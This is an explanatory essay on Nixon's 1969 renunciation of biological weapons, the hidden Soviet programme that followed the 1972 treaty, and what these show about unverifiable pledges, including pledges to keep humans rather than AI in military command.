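# Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, the hidden Soviet programme, and pledges to keep humans in military command

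## Background: the weapons, the two governments and the problem of a promise no one can check

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease. He asked no other government for anything in exchange. The Soviet Union, America's Cold War rival, and the United States both signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972, but within about two years the Soviet Union had begun a large secret expansion of its biological weapons work. Historians and former officials still disagree about what the American decision achieved and whether it affected Soviet plans. The episode bears on a newer promise by several governments that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will make certain military decisions. Rivals have great trouble checking whether governments keep that promise.

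### Germs, poisons and toxins

A biological weapon is a living microorganism or virus prepared, with its means of delivery, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. *Biological weapons*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes two parts, an agent and a delivery mechanism, and mentions bombs, missiles and aircraft spray tanks among the mechanisms that past programmes built. An attacker can target livestock or harvests, as well as soldiers, to cause food shortages.

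The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty against these weapons, defines a chemical weapon in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* as a chemical used to kill or harm through its toxic properties. A poison can harm only the people it reaches, but a germ multiplies inside its victim and some kinds spread from person to person, so the amount an attacker releases does not firmly limit how many people fall ill. Disease also takes time to appear, and the first victims look like ordinary patients. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs warns that investigators would find it hard to tell an attack from an accident or a natural outbreak, and notes that governments have made false accusations of biological attack.

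Toxins fall between chemical and biological weapons. A toxin is a nonliving poison made by a living organism, such as ricin from castor beans. It cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so its effects resemble those of a chemical weapon, though its production may begin with a living culture. The OPCW explains that both modern treaties cover toxins for this reason. Nixon's November 1969 announcement left their status open, and his government renounced them separately three months later.

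### Why a vaccine plant can make weapons

A factory that makes a bacterial vaccine has to grow large amounts of a microbe in fermenters, which are closed tanks of warm nutrient liquid. It has to keep the culture pure, protect the staff from infection and preserve the product for storage. A weapons factory needs the same tanks, precautions and staff training. Much of the difference is in which strain the factory grows and what happens to the product afterwards, and a visitor can learn little about either by looking at the equipment. Equipment, knowledge or software that serves both permitted and forbidden purposes is called dual use.

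Research is ambiguous in the same way. Scientists testing a vaccine need the disease it is meant to stop, and those planning a defence need some idea of how an attack would go. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, was the top-secret directive in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, passed the decision of 25 November to the departments concerned. It confined American work to defence but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defenders needed it. A foreign observer who learned of one such experiment could not have told from that alone whether the United States was keeping its promise.

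The later treaty could therefore not simply ban a list of microbes or machines. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), a commentary from the law-of-war centre at West Point, Article I requires parties to give up any agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers microbes that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, but it also makes the legality of a given tank depend on what its owner intends.

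### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

Diplomats first wrote biological weapons into an international agreement in 1925, at a conference on the arms trade. The conference opened in Geneva on 4 May under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. According to *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, Senator Theodore Burton of the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, and General Sosnkowski of Poland asked that any decision about gas apply equally to the materials of bacteriological warfare.

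A technical committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, then gave up on the export ban because the materials of gas warfare were ordinary industrial goods. One expert, a Columbia University professor, told the committee that chemical factories could switch to weapons "almost overnight", and that this made countries fear any neighbour with a strong chemical industry. An export ban would also have favoured the countries that could make gas at home. The delegates settled for prohibiting the use of gas.

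The Protocol they signed on 17 June 1925 is barely a page long. Its parties accept the existing prohibition on gas, extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and agree to be bound "as between themselves" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). The Protocol left them free to develop, produce and stockpile the weapons. The phrase "as between themselves" weakened it further. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads the phrase as making the Protocol a contract, so that once one belligerent breaks it, the victim may retaliate in kind, and a party has no obligations under it to states that have not joined. Many governments spelled this out in formal reservations when they joined. The Lieber Institute concludes that the reservations in effect reduced the Protocol to a ban on using biological weapons first.

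Japan signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it. The molecular biologist Neha Suresh writes in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* that by 1932 Japan had set up Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, where it prepared anthrax and plague as weapons under the guise of public health research. Japanese forces later used biological weapons in China. The United States had also signed the protocol but had still not ratified it in 1969. The norm against using these weapons has nonetheless lasted. Zanders counts 146 parties to the protocol as of April 2025 and reports that most legal scholars now think the ban on use binds all states, even those that have not joined.

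The Protocol has no verification clauses. This matters less for a ban on use than for a ban on possession, because the victims of an attack witness it, although an outbreak of disease leaves more room for argument than a cloud of gas. A government can break a ban on possession inside a building that no foreigner enters, and there are no victims unless something goes wrong. In 1969 the United States went from opposing the use of biological weapons to giving up the weapons themselves, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

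### The two governments and the main dates

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had offensive biological programmes, aimed at attack as well as protection. Suresh dates the American one from 1943 to 1969 and mentions anti-crop agents and anthrax for release from the air. The Soviet programme included anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the government hid it behind civilian research. Even inside the American government, few people had looked at the subject as a whole. Nixon recalled in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that during his eight years on the National Security Council under Eisenhower, any appraisal of what the United States or other nations possessed had been "really considered taboo".

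The main dates are these:

- 17 June 1925: Governments sign the Geneva Protocol. It enters into force on 8 February 1928.
- About 1928: The Soviet Union begins military work on biological weapons.
- 1960s: The American and Soviet programmes both develop weapons for use against people.
- 25 November 1969: Nixon renounces biological weapons and backs a British draft treaty against them.
- February 1970: Nixon extends the renunciation to toxins. A *New York Times* report that FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reprinted has the White House calling this another step that it was willing to take "unilaterally".
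- 10 April 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature, a date that UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* records. The United States and the Soviet Union both sign.
- 1973 or 1974: The Soviet government sets up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that will carry out much of the secret weapons work.
- 26 March 1975: The Convention enters into force.
- 1979: Anthrax breaks out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet authorities blame tainted meat, while American intelligence suspects a leak from a military facility.
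- 1989: Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defects to Britain and describes the programme from the inside.
- 1992: President Boris Yeltsin admits that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the Convention.

Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the treaty was signed. During that time, the most public sign of a Soviet violation was the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The Soviet government had an innocent explanation for it, which was proved false only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

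### Renunciation, treaty, verification and unobservable restraint

Arguments about 1969 easily go wrong when people confuse different kinds of promise. A renunciation is a government's decision to give up a weapon without a treaty or a matching promise from others. A treaty is a written agreement in which states take on obligations together. Verification is any agreed procedure for checking that another party keeps its promise. An unobservable restraint is one that a rival cannot confirm from outside.

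Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, draw on the same underground water in a dry summer. If Ana tells Ben that she will stop watering her lawn whatever he does, she has made a renunciation. If they both sign a note giving up lawn watering, they have a treaty. If the note also lets each of them inspect the other's garden and water meter, they have verification. Now suppose there are no inspections and a high wall separates the gardens. Each house has a cellar pump that also supplies the kitchen, so neither neighbour can tell from the sound of a pump whether the other is watering the lawn. Ana's restraint is now unobservable, because Ben sees and hears the same things whether or not she keeps her word.

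Ana cannot win Ben's trust by keeping her promise, because he cannot see that she is keeping it. Promising to stop only for as long as Ben does would not help much either, since that works only if she can tell when he has started again. If she still chooses not to water her lawn, she needs a reason that applies even though Ben may be watering his at night. Perhaps she doesn't value her lawn much, or hopes that her example will influence the rest of the street.

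Observability comes in degrees. Ana might invite Ben to look at her brown grass, from which he could learn something about that week but less about August. She might also let him talk to her gardener. Either would be better than nothing, though not as good as a meter. Much of the later argument about biological weapons concerns such partial measures.

A treaty does not by itself solve this problem. Under the 1972 Convention, unlike the Geneva Protocol, each party commits itself separately, and Article I, in the text NTI reproduces, includes the words "never in any circumstance", so one state's cheating does not release the others. This is a much stronger legal undertaking than a contract between belligerents. But the Convention has no inspection system. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, they added a legal obligation to the American renunciation, though each still had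 to judge the other's conduct from a distance.

Nixon's government knew that it might be the only one holding back. In his written statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by "an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints", and that the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. The secret directive gave the same task to the Director of Central Intelligence. The American promise therefore rested partly on confidence that the United States would notice a danger in time, or could cope if it did not, rather than on an assumption that the Soviet Union would follow suit. How far that confidence was justified is one question the evidence has to settle. Soviet officials, in turn, had no agreed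 way to confirm that the American programme had stopped.

The worry about promises no one can check is older than the Cold War. At Geneva in 1925 the Hungarian delegate, Zoltan de Baranyai, warned that a country might fall asleep "trusting to an international undertaking" and wake up defenceless. The Trench recounts that he proposed publishing every discovery about protection against gas, reasoning that nobody would use a weapon against people who could defend themselves. This would have made cheating less useful, though no easier to detect. Other delegates objected that rules about defence would concede that gas warfare might happen, and he withdrew the idea.

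### Delegating command decisions to AI

A military command decision is a choice such as whether to launch a weapon, which target to strike or whether to treat a radar signal as an attack. Delegation means letting an AI system make such a decision, or following its advice so regularly that human approval becomes a formality. Delegation can therefore occur even when a person must approve every decision. For example, an officer may have to press a button to approve each strike that a system recommends. She makes the decision if she weighs the recommendation and sometimes refuses, but the system makes it if she has only a few seconds, no independent information and a habit of approving. The written procedure is the same in both cases. A human-control pledge is a government's public promise that people, not AI, will make specified military decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons.

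A pledge to keep humans in military command raises the same problem as the 1969 renunciation, because it asks a state for restraint that its rivals cannot see. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a command bunker, but it cannot show whether the officer inside is exercising judgement. The same computers and much of the same software can also sort intelligence reports or plan supply routes, which no pledge forbids. A government could keep its promise for years and have little proof of it, or break it through a software update or a gradual change of habit while its officers stayed in their posts. It may be tempted to break it if its generals believe that machines decide faster and suspect that the other side has already handed decisions over to them. A state considering such a pledge therefore has to ask, as the United States had to ask about biological weapons, whether the restraint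 is worth keeping even if the rival cheats, and whether there is any way to find out.

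## Four readings of the episode

Writers have drawn four main lessons from the episode. Some think the United States was right to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, because the weapons were not worth having. Some conclude from the Soviet programme that a ban without inspection encourages cheating. Others argue that a rival will not believe a promise it cannot check. Still others argue that the case teaches little about any other technology, since governments give up only what they hardly want. A person can hold more than one of these views, and might think, for example, that Nixon chose well but the diplomats then wrote a bad treaty.

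### The weapon was not worth having

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who wrote papers on biological weapons for Kissinger in 1969, formed his view of them in the summer of 1963, when he was a consultant at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That summer he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), he recalled a seven-storey building with false windows, which his guide said held a fermenter for anthrax. When Meselson asked why the United States was making anthrax, the guide answered that biological weapons would save money because they were a lot cheaper than nuclear ones.

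Meselson soon decided that the low price of biological weapons was the best reason to stop. A country that can afford nuclear weapons gains nothing when a comparable weapon appears that almost anyone can afford. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He wanted strategic weapons to stay so expensive that only the United States, or failing that only its friends, could have them. This argument rests on American self-interest, so even someone with no moral objection to germ warfare can accept it. Meselson also hated to see anyone turn his own science to this use, and he feared attacks so stealthy that countries could no longer tell war from peace, but he expected the argument about cost to persuade officials.

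The argument also depends on the claim that an American programme would pioneer a technology that would leak out, so that other states could copy it. Meselson made this claim in a letter to Kissinger in September 1969, according to The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*. Soviet history supports him. In a 2013 lecture published by CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, reports that Soviet scientists learned a good deal from two books of the 1940s by Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory at Fort Detrick during the war. He also reports that Soviet engineers adapted a bomblet almost directly from an American design. The Defense Department had let such designs into print in 1963, and it did so again in 1974, five years after Nixon's announcement that he was ending the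 programme.

Nixon's government regarded Soviet cheating as irrelevant to the strategic rationale for renunciation, Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), a study for the National Defense University. Meselson's reasoning helps to explain why. He was worried about states that could not afford nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of them. A secret Soviet stock of biological weapons would add to a danger that Americans already lived with, but would not give them a reason to keep their own. When Statecraft's interviewer asked what his work taught about deterrence, Meselson replied that he had never written about it; his advice had been "don't have it in the first place".

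Meselson did want a treaty, and he expected that someone might break it. He told the Future of Life Institute that with a treaty, the United States could at least go after violators, which it could hardly do while making the same weapons, and many countries would never start making them. He thinks a treaty is worth having even without inspections, for a reason he credits to a Soviet negotiator. If a committee is deciding whether to build biological weapons, someone from the foreign ministry may ask what will happen if the other side finds out. Heads of state need to believe each other, and a leader caught lying may find that nobody will negotiate with him.

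The treaty did not restrain the Soviet government, although this reading is a reasonable account of how a treaty might restrain a government that nobody inspects. If anyone from the foreign ministry argued for compliance in Moscow, he lost. Leitenberg reports that Mikhail Gorbachev later lied about the programme to Western leaders in person.

### A ban without inspection invites cheating

In the CISSM lecture, Leitenberg concludes from that failure that without verification, a state can cheat on a treaty about strategic weapons "successfully for 18 years".

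He starts with the drafting. Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 banned research and provided for verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators who settled the final text deleted both provisions. According to a CISSM summary of his research, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the offensive programme at the end of 1971. Soviet representatives signed the Convention the following April. The Soviet government had therefore decided to break the treaty before signing it, and signed knowing there would be no inspections. About eighteen years passed between that decision and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in October 1989.

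Much of the evidence concerns how easily officials lied. In May 1990 the American and British governments formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. Ken Alibek, then deputy director of Biopreparat, took the reply that his organisation had helped to write to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Leitenberg adds that supposedly only four men, including Gorbachev, knew everything about the programme. Some Soviet diplomats might therefore have denied the accusation honestly. Leitenberg concludes that a government designed to keep secrets from its own members is unlikely to be open with foreigners.

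Leitenberg writes that a state without inspectors on its territory can cheat. Whether the lack of inspectors also tempted Soviet leaders is harder to establish. He names the chance of a one-sided advantage as one motive, citing Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected. The New York Review of Books also describes the Soviet government as seizing on the Convention to acquire a monopoly. But Leitenberg also gives a more ordinary motive. The four scientists who proposed the expansion to the Central Committee in 1971 wanted money for molecular genetics, and military work was a way to get it. Inspections would have made their plan harder to hide, but the scientists would have wanted laboratories anyway.

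Meselson thinks that people who dismiss verification misunderstand it. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody expects to find every forbidden object. A government has to keep looking and impose a heavy penalty if it finds even one, so that every secret building is a large risk for a cheat. The events of 1990 pose a problem for this view. The United States and Britain had evidence from a defector who had directed one of the institutes. By Leitenberg's account, they told Moscow that they hoped to settle the matter quietly, without public discussion, because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was caught but faced only a small penalty. Inspectors could have supplied evidence earlier, but Western leaders would still have had to be willing to use it.

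Those who blame the missing inspections disagree on a remedy. Leitenberg faults the United States for rejecting a draft verification protocol in 2001, after six years of negotiation. Meselson told Statecraft that he would welcome a protocol if it created more security than insecurity, but that a feeble one could do harm by showing how easy it was to get away with cheating. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, attacks a more basic assumption, calling it "culturally egotistical" of Americans to suppose that their opponents share their goals and will respond to patient reasoning. If he is right about the Soviet Union, a better-drafted treaty would have affected how it cheated more than whether it wanted to.

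### A rival will not believe what it cannot see

Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and a historian of Soviet policy, describes in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) how American intelligence misled Moscow about biological weapons. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, passed his superiors false reports that the United States was still running a hidden biological programme despite Nixon's promise. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work at about the time these reports were arriving. In his subtitle, Garthoff asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

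Garthoff's worry does not depend on this one operation. A Soviet official in 1971 who sincerely wanted to know whether the Americans had stopped could have read Nixon's statement and perhaps visited Fort Detrick. The CISSM lecture recounts that the United States converted its old weapons sites and invited Soviet officials of ministerial rank to see them. Leitenberg calls their response "dismissive, disdainful". That response may be understandable, because a converted laboratory shows only that work has stopped in that laboratory, and these officials served a government that passed off its own weapons institutes as civilian ones. A spy, unlike a visitor, seems to know what happens in the buildings guests don't see, so one false report from him could outweigh a good deal of honest evidence.

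Besides acting in good faith, a president who makes such a promise therefore needs to know what his intelligence services are telling the other side, and to stop them if they are contradicting him. Leitenberg, who otherwise puts most of the blame on Moscow, calls the American deception "inconceivably stupid" and attributes it to secrecy and poor oversight.

The evidence that the deception changed Soviet policy is weak. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' notice of the history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says only that the campaign may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Leitenberg also reports that the available Politburo documents do not mention the American disinformation. The case for a causal link therefore rests mostly on timing.

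Garthoff's explanation, that Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they feared a hidden American one, also requires them to have thought that the Americans had not stopped, whereas the argument about temptation has them expecting a monopoly and therefore believing that the Americans had. Soviet behaviour looks much the same either way. According to the New York Review of Books, Soviet authorities hoped for a monopoly while telling their scientists that the Convention was a screen for American work. If that is accurate, the authorities had encouraged the scientists' disbelief, and what the scientists later remembered is weak evidence of what the leadership thought.

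### Governments give up only what they hardly want

The case for learning little from 1969 draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* appeared in 1992. Sibylle Bauer, writing on conventional arms control after the Cold War, summarises what she calls his arms control paradox, that countries can agree to arms control only when they do not need it. Enemies who expect to fight want the weapons that an agreement would limit. Countries that do not expect to fight can agree easily, but they were in little danger from each other. According to the book's jacket summary on LibraryCat, Gray also claims that the success of arms talks has "merely reflected the temperature of international relations".

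Gray writes about the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear negotiations that began in 1969, but his argument extends easily to biological weapons, and Meselson supplies much of the evidence. When the Future of Life Institute asked him how much resistance he had met, he first said that "we didn't need them". He said none of the armed services wanted to buy them. As a sign of how little the weapons mattered, he pointed out that the military office in charge of chemical and biological weapons almost never had a general, while the artillery and the infantry had many.

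Meselson also discussed chemical weapons, which did have a military use. An army under chemical attack has to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows it down, so a side that alone had chemical weapons would gain a real advantage. He thought the United States needed to keep its chemical weapons until it could be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would give up its own, which meant waiting for a treaty with inspections. The United States therefore gave up biological weapons without conditions but bargained over chemical ones. This comparison is the best support for applying Gray's argument to 1969, because the rival in both cases was the Soviet Union and only the usefulness of the weapons differed much.

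Some evidence points the other way. Tucker wrote in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, that Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years of effort. Gray's argument is also circular if the only proof that a government did not value a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, because no case could then count against him. Meselson's remark about generals helps avoid this problem, since it is evidence of how the weapon was regarded before Nixon made his decision.

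The Soviet programme is harder for Gray's followers to explain. Leitenberg describes a vast research and production effort with weak means of delivery and no identified target, and suspects "an acquisition program run amok". If he is right, the Soviet Union expanded its work on a weapon of doubtful military use at about the time the United States was abandoning it. Low military value may make a weapon easier to give up, but evidently someone in power also has to want to give it up.

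Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argues that rivals have common as well as conflicting interests, perhaps most of all in military affairs, and that the common ones make arms control possible. Bauer also thinks that arms control remains useful, partly because it now includes exchanges of information and other ways of building confidence. Neither argument shows that a government would give up a weapon it badly wanted when it could not check on its rival. Meselson himself was unsure how far his success would apply elsewhere. He said that treaties on war between robots might be much harder to get, but that he had not thought enough about the subject to have an opinion.

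### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on five questions of fact. One is how sincere and complete the American renunciation was. If the United States had kept a hidden offensive programme, Soviet suspicion would have been correct, and nobody could cite 1969 as an example of real restraint. Even the pace of disarmament is uncertain. Leitenberg says the stockpile's destruction finished in mid-1971, while Tucker writes that it took about three years after the ban on toxins.

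People also disagree about whether disbelief in the American renunciation drove Soviet policy. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Zilinskas (2016) set out to explain why the Soviet Union did nearly the opposite of what the United States did at about the same time, and he describes a programme that newly discovered biotechnologies were meant to drive. Soviet leaders could have found genetic engineering attractive whatever they thought the Americans were doing.

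It is unclear whether inspectors could have checked Soviet compliance in 1975. Leitenberg reports that when Western teams visited Soviet and Russian sites in the early 1990s, their hosts lied to them, yet the visits confirmed what the American and British governments suspected. But those teams had a defector's account to guide them. Inspectors in 1975 would have had to work out for themselves which vaccine plants to worry about.

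The harm done by the cheating is a separate matter from its scale. According to the CISSM lecture, every agent the Soviet Union stockpiled was of the older generation and had not been genetically modified. The spread of the weapons to poorer states would have been more damaging to Meselson's argument. Leitenberg judges that they spread minimally after 1992, though he also says Russia negotiated in 1994 and 1995 to supply Iraq with a complete production plant.

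Finally, people have to decide whether letting AI make command decisions is much like the biological weapons Nixon gave up. If generals want the speed of machines far more than they ever wanted those weapons, Gray's argument suggests that few governments will hold back for long. But if handing command decisions to AI mainly endangers the government that does it, that government has a reason to keep people in command even if its rival does not.

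## What the United States gave up, why, and what it kept

According to Tucker and Mahan, in 1969 the Army had a biological weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick, an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker counted two lethal microbes, three meant to sicken rather than kill, and two toxins in the stockpile. The declassified papers show who wanted to give these weapons up and who did not, and that American officials worried early on about whether anyone would believe them.

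### From Laird's request to the final report

The review began on 30 April 1969, when Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to Kissinger that he was increasingly concerned about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and "our public posture". Kissinger shared the concern, and on 23 May he advised Nixon that the uncertainty of American policy and growing public attention called for a full study. Kissinger (1969) ordered it five days later in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. He asked an interagency group to report by 5 September on what threat the United States faced, when it might use such weapons, how it should test and store them, and what position it should take on arms control. He also asked the group to consider costs, allies, the environment and public relations.

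The review was late because the Defense Department was late with its papers, which Laird had asked to see while his staff were still drafting them. In September Ronald Spiers, the State Department official who chaired the group, wrote to Kissinger about the delay, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the official papers, also lists a letter from Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations. The General Assembly was considering a Soviet proposal to ban chemical and biological weapons, and Yost warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington still had no position.

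In a summary of the group's draft, the National Security Council staff admitted that the United States had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" from which anyone could work out what the programmes were for. A senior committee discussed the draft on 30 October and sent it back for changes. According to the minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019), the committee wanted biological and chemical issues in separate categories and a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. Distinguishing offensive from defensive research proved much harder than separating biological from chemical issues.

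The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists outside the government, had already finished its own study that summer. Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, sent its findings to Kissinger in a letter of 22 October, described in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The panel wanted the United States to renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stocks and never build new ones. DuBridge agreed and urged Kissinger to publicise any such decision widely. He thought years of inconsistent policy had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that a quiet announcement would not reduce.

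The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the review's final report, went to the Council on 10 November. It gave Nixon the options of keeping lethal biological weapons, incapacitating ones, or only a research programme. If he kept only research, he had to decide whether to allow work on attack as well as defence. The departments agreed that defensive research should continue, that the United States needed better intelligence about foreign programmes, and that it should not be the first to use lethal agents.

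The deepest split over the weapons was inside the Pentagon. Laird, the Secretary of Defense, wanted only research, for defence and to guard against technological surprise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a biological capability. The diplomats and the scientists sided with Laird, and on 17 November Spiers advised the Secretary of State, William Rogers, to do the same.

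### General Wheeler's case

The National Security Council met on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons, partly because the United States had great difficulty verifying what its enemies had. This was a serious concern, because a country that closes its factories and disperses its specialists cannot quickly reverse the decision if it later discovers that its rival has carried on. With poor intelligence, it may discover this very late.

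Wheeler was right about the intelligence. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed the Council on Soviet chemical and biological warfare that day, but his agency had little information. Meselson told Statecraft that when he visited the CIA in 1963 to ask what other countries were doing, it had suspicions "but very little hard knowledge". Nixon gave up the weapons without knowing what the Soviet Union had. The first annual review of the new policy reached him in February 1971, and Wampler reports that its covering memorandum still described American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes as inadequate.

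But Wheeler's opponents could accept everything he said about intelligence and still reply, along the lines of Meselson's argument, that a country with nuclear weapons to deter an attack did not need biological weapons as well. They could treat ignorance about the Soviet programme as a reason to spend more on intelligence and vaccines, as every department already wanted, but not on biological weapons. This reply is weaker if a president would not use nuclear weapons in response to an outbreak of disease whose origin was disputed, and readers who doubt that a president would do so will find Wheeler's case more persuasive than the Council did.

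He gave way, and the papers suggest why. He was outnumbered, and his own Secretary was among those against him. The decision may also have been largely settled before he spoke. *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), a draft that apparently dates from the day before the meeting, already committed the government to supporting international efforts to limit biological programmes to defensive research. The Chiefs were also going to keep what they valued most, chemical weapons, which the official summary describes as the main subject of the meeting.

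The Chiefs continued to resist over details. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger in 1970, reported that they and the Army wanted to keep Fort Detrick running at half capacity. Two other Pentagon offices proposed giving the fort's laboratories to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare and moving the defensive work elsewhere.

### What Nixon signed, and his reasons

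Kissinger told the British embassy of the decision on 24 November, and Nixon announced it the next day. The secret directive that carried it out, National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), first required officials to replace the term "chemical and biological warfare" with separate references to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. In the text that the Office of the Historian publishes, Nixon renounced all use of lethal or incapacitating biological weapons, even in retaliation. He promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but kept them for deterrence and retaliation. He entirely exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Wampler's introduction wrongly describes the decision as also ending the offensive chemical programme.

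Nixon also associated the United States with the "principles and objectives" of the British draft treaty, but asked the State Department and the arms control agency to advise him later about particular provisions. The renunciation took effect at once, without waiting for the treaty.

Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. Tucker, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, calls these reasons "demonstrably false". He writes that large field trials in the 1960s had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and that none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person. But the US Army (2009), in a history of its programme written in 1977 and later released with deletions, gave a lack of assured control as the main reason the weapons had not been accepted as militarily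 useful. Both may be right, because a cloud of germs might drift roughly where the scientists expected and still be of little use to a general who has to wait days to learn how many enemy soldiers are ill. Tucker is surely right about the epidemics, though, at least for the weapons the United States had.

If the official reasons were partly wrong, others must have contributed to the decision. Historians usually mention the low military value of the weapons and the protection that nuclear weapons already gave. Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, a small piece of evidence that the subject mattered little to them.

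Tucker also thinks that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that biological weapons were not worth the trouble. This would explain the false reasons well, because a government that had learned from secret trials how many people these weapons could kill would have good reason to call them unreliable if it did not want others to find out. Meselson had warned Kissinger about the danger of cheap weapons, so the idea was in circulation. But Tucker offers this as a plausible reading, and he cites no document in which Nixon gives this motive.

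The wish to protect chemical weapons is easier to document. Laird told his staff in the summer of 1969 that the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" lumped together two separate programmes, and NSDM 35 adopted his view in its first paragraph. On 9 December he wrote to other departments at greater length, arguing that the two had different value as deterrents and that separating them promised "potential humanitarian dividends". Once the public saw germs and gas as separate, a president could win credit for giving up germs while modernising gas. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) records that the government kept its nerve-agent plants in reserve, whereas Guhin proposed telling the public that the biological plant at Pine Bluff would not even be mothballed.

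Public opinion was another reason. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway had gone wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep on nearby grazing land. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. An act of Congress approved on 19 November 1969, six days before Nixon's announcement, restricted the transport and open-air testing of these agents. Nixon also saw a political benefit. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, noted in his diary that the President wanted Kissinger to tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved such a thing. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the published papers adds a diplomatic purpose, saying that the announcement was supposed to prepare the way for the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol and for a treaty against biological weapons. The Senate approved neither during Nixon's first term.

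Public pressure explains why the review took place in 1969, since both Laird and Kissinger gave it as a reason for starting one. It explains the result less well, because the dead sheep, tear gas and herbicides all concerned chemicals. The pressure to give up chemical weapons was therefore at least as strong, yet Nixon kept them. If he gave up only biological weapons because they were judged less useful, as Meselson's comparison of the two suggests, the restraint depended on a judgement that new science could overturn. In 1977 the Army's historians warned that genetic engineering might one day give biological weapons the precise control they had lacked.

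### The toxins

Within weeks of the announcement, newspapers were reporting a quarrel over toxins, whose status Nixon had left open. If they counted as biological weapons, he had already renounced them, but if they counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep them. On 18 December Guhin told Kissinger that the United States had 23,000 cartridges of a lethal toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one, and tiny research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved further research. Guhin and DuBridge thought toxins were properly classed as chemicals, DuBridge because they cannot reproduce. Kissinger ordered a separate review on 31 December.

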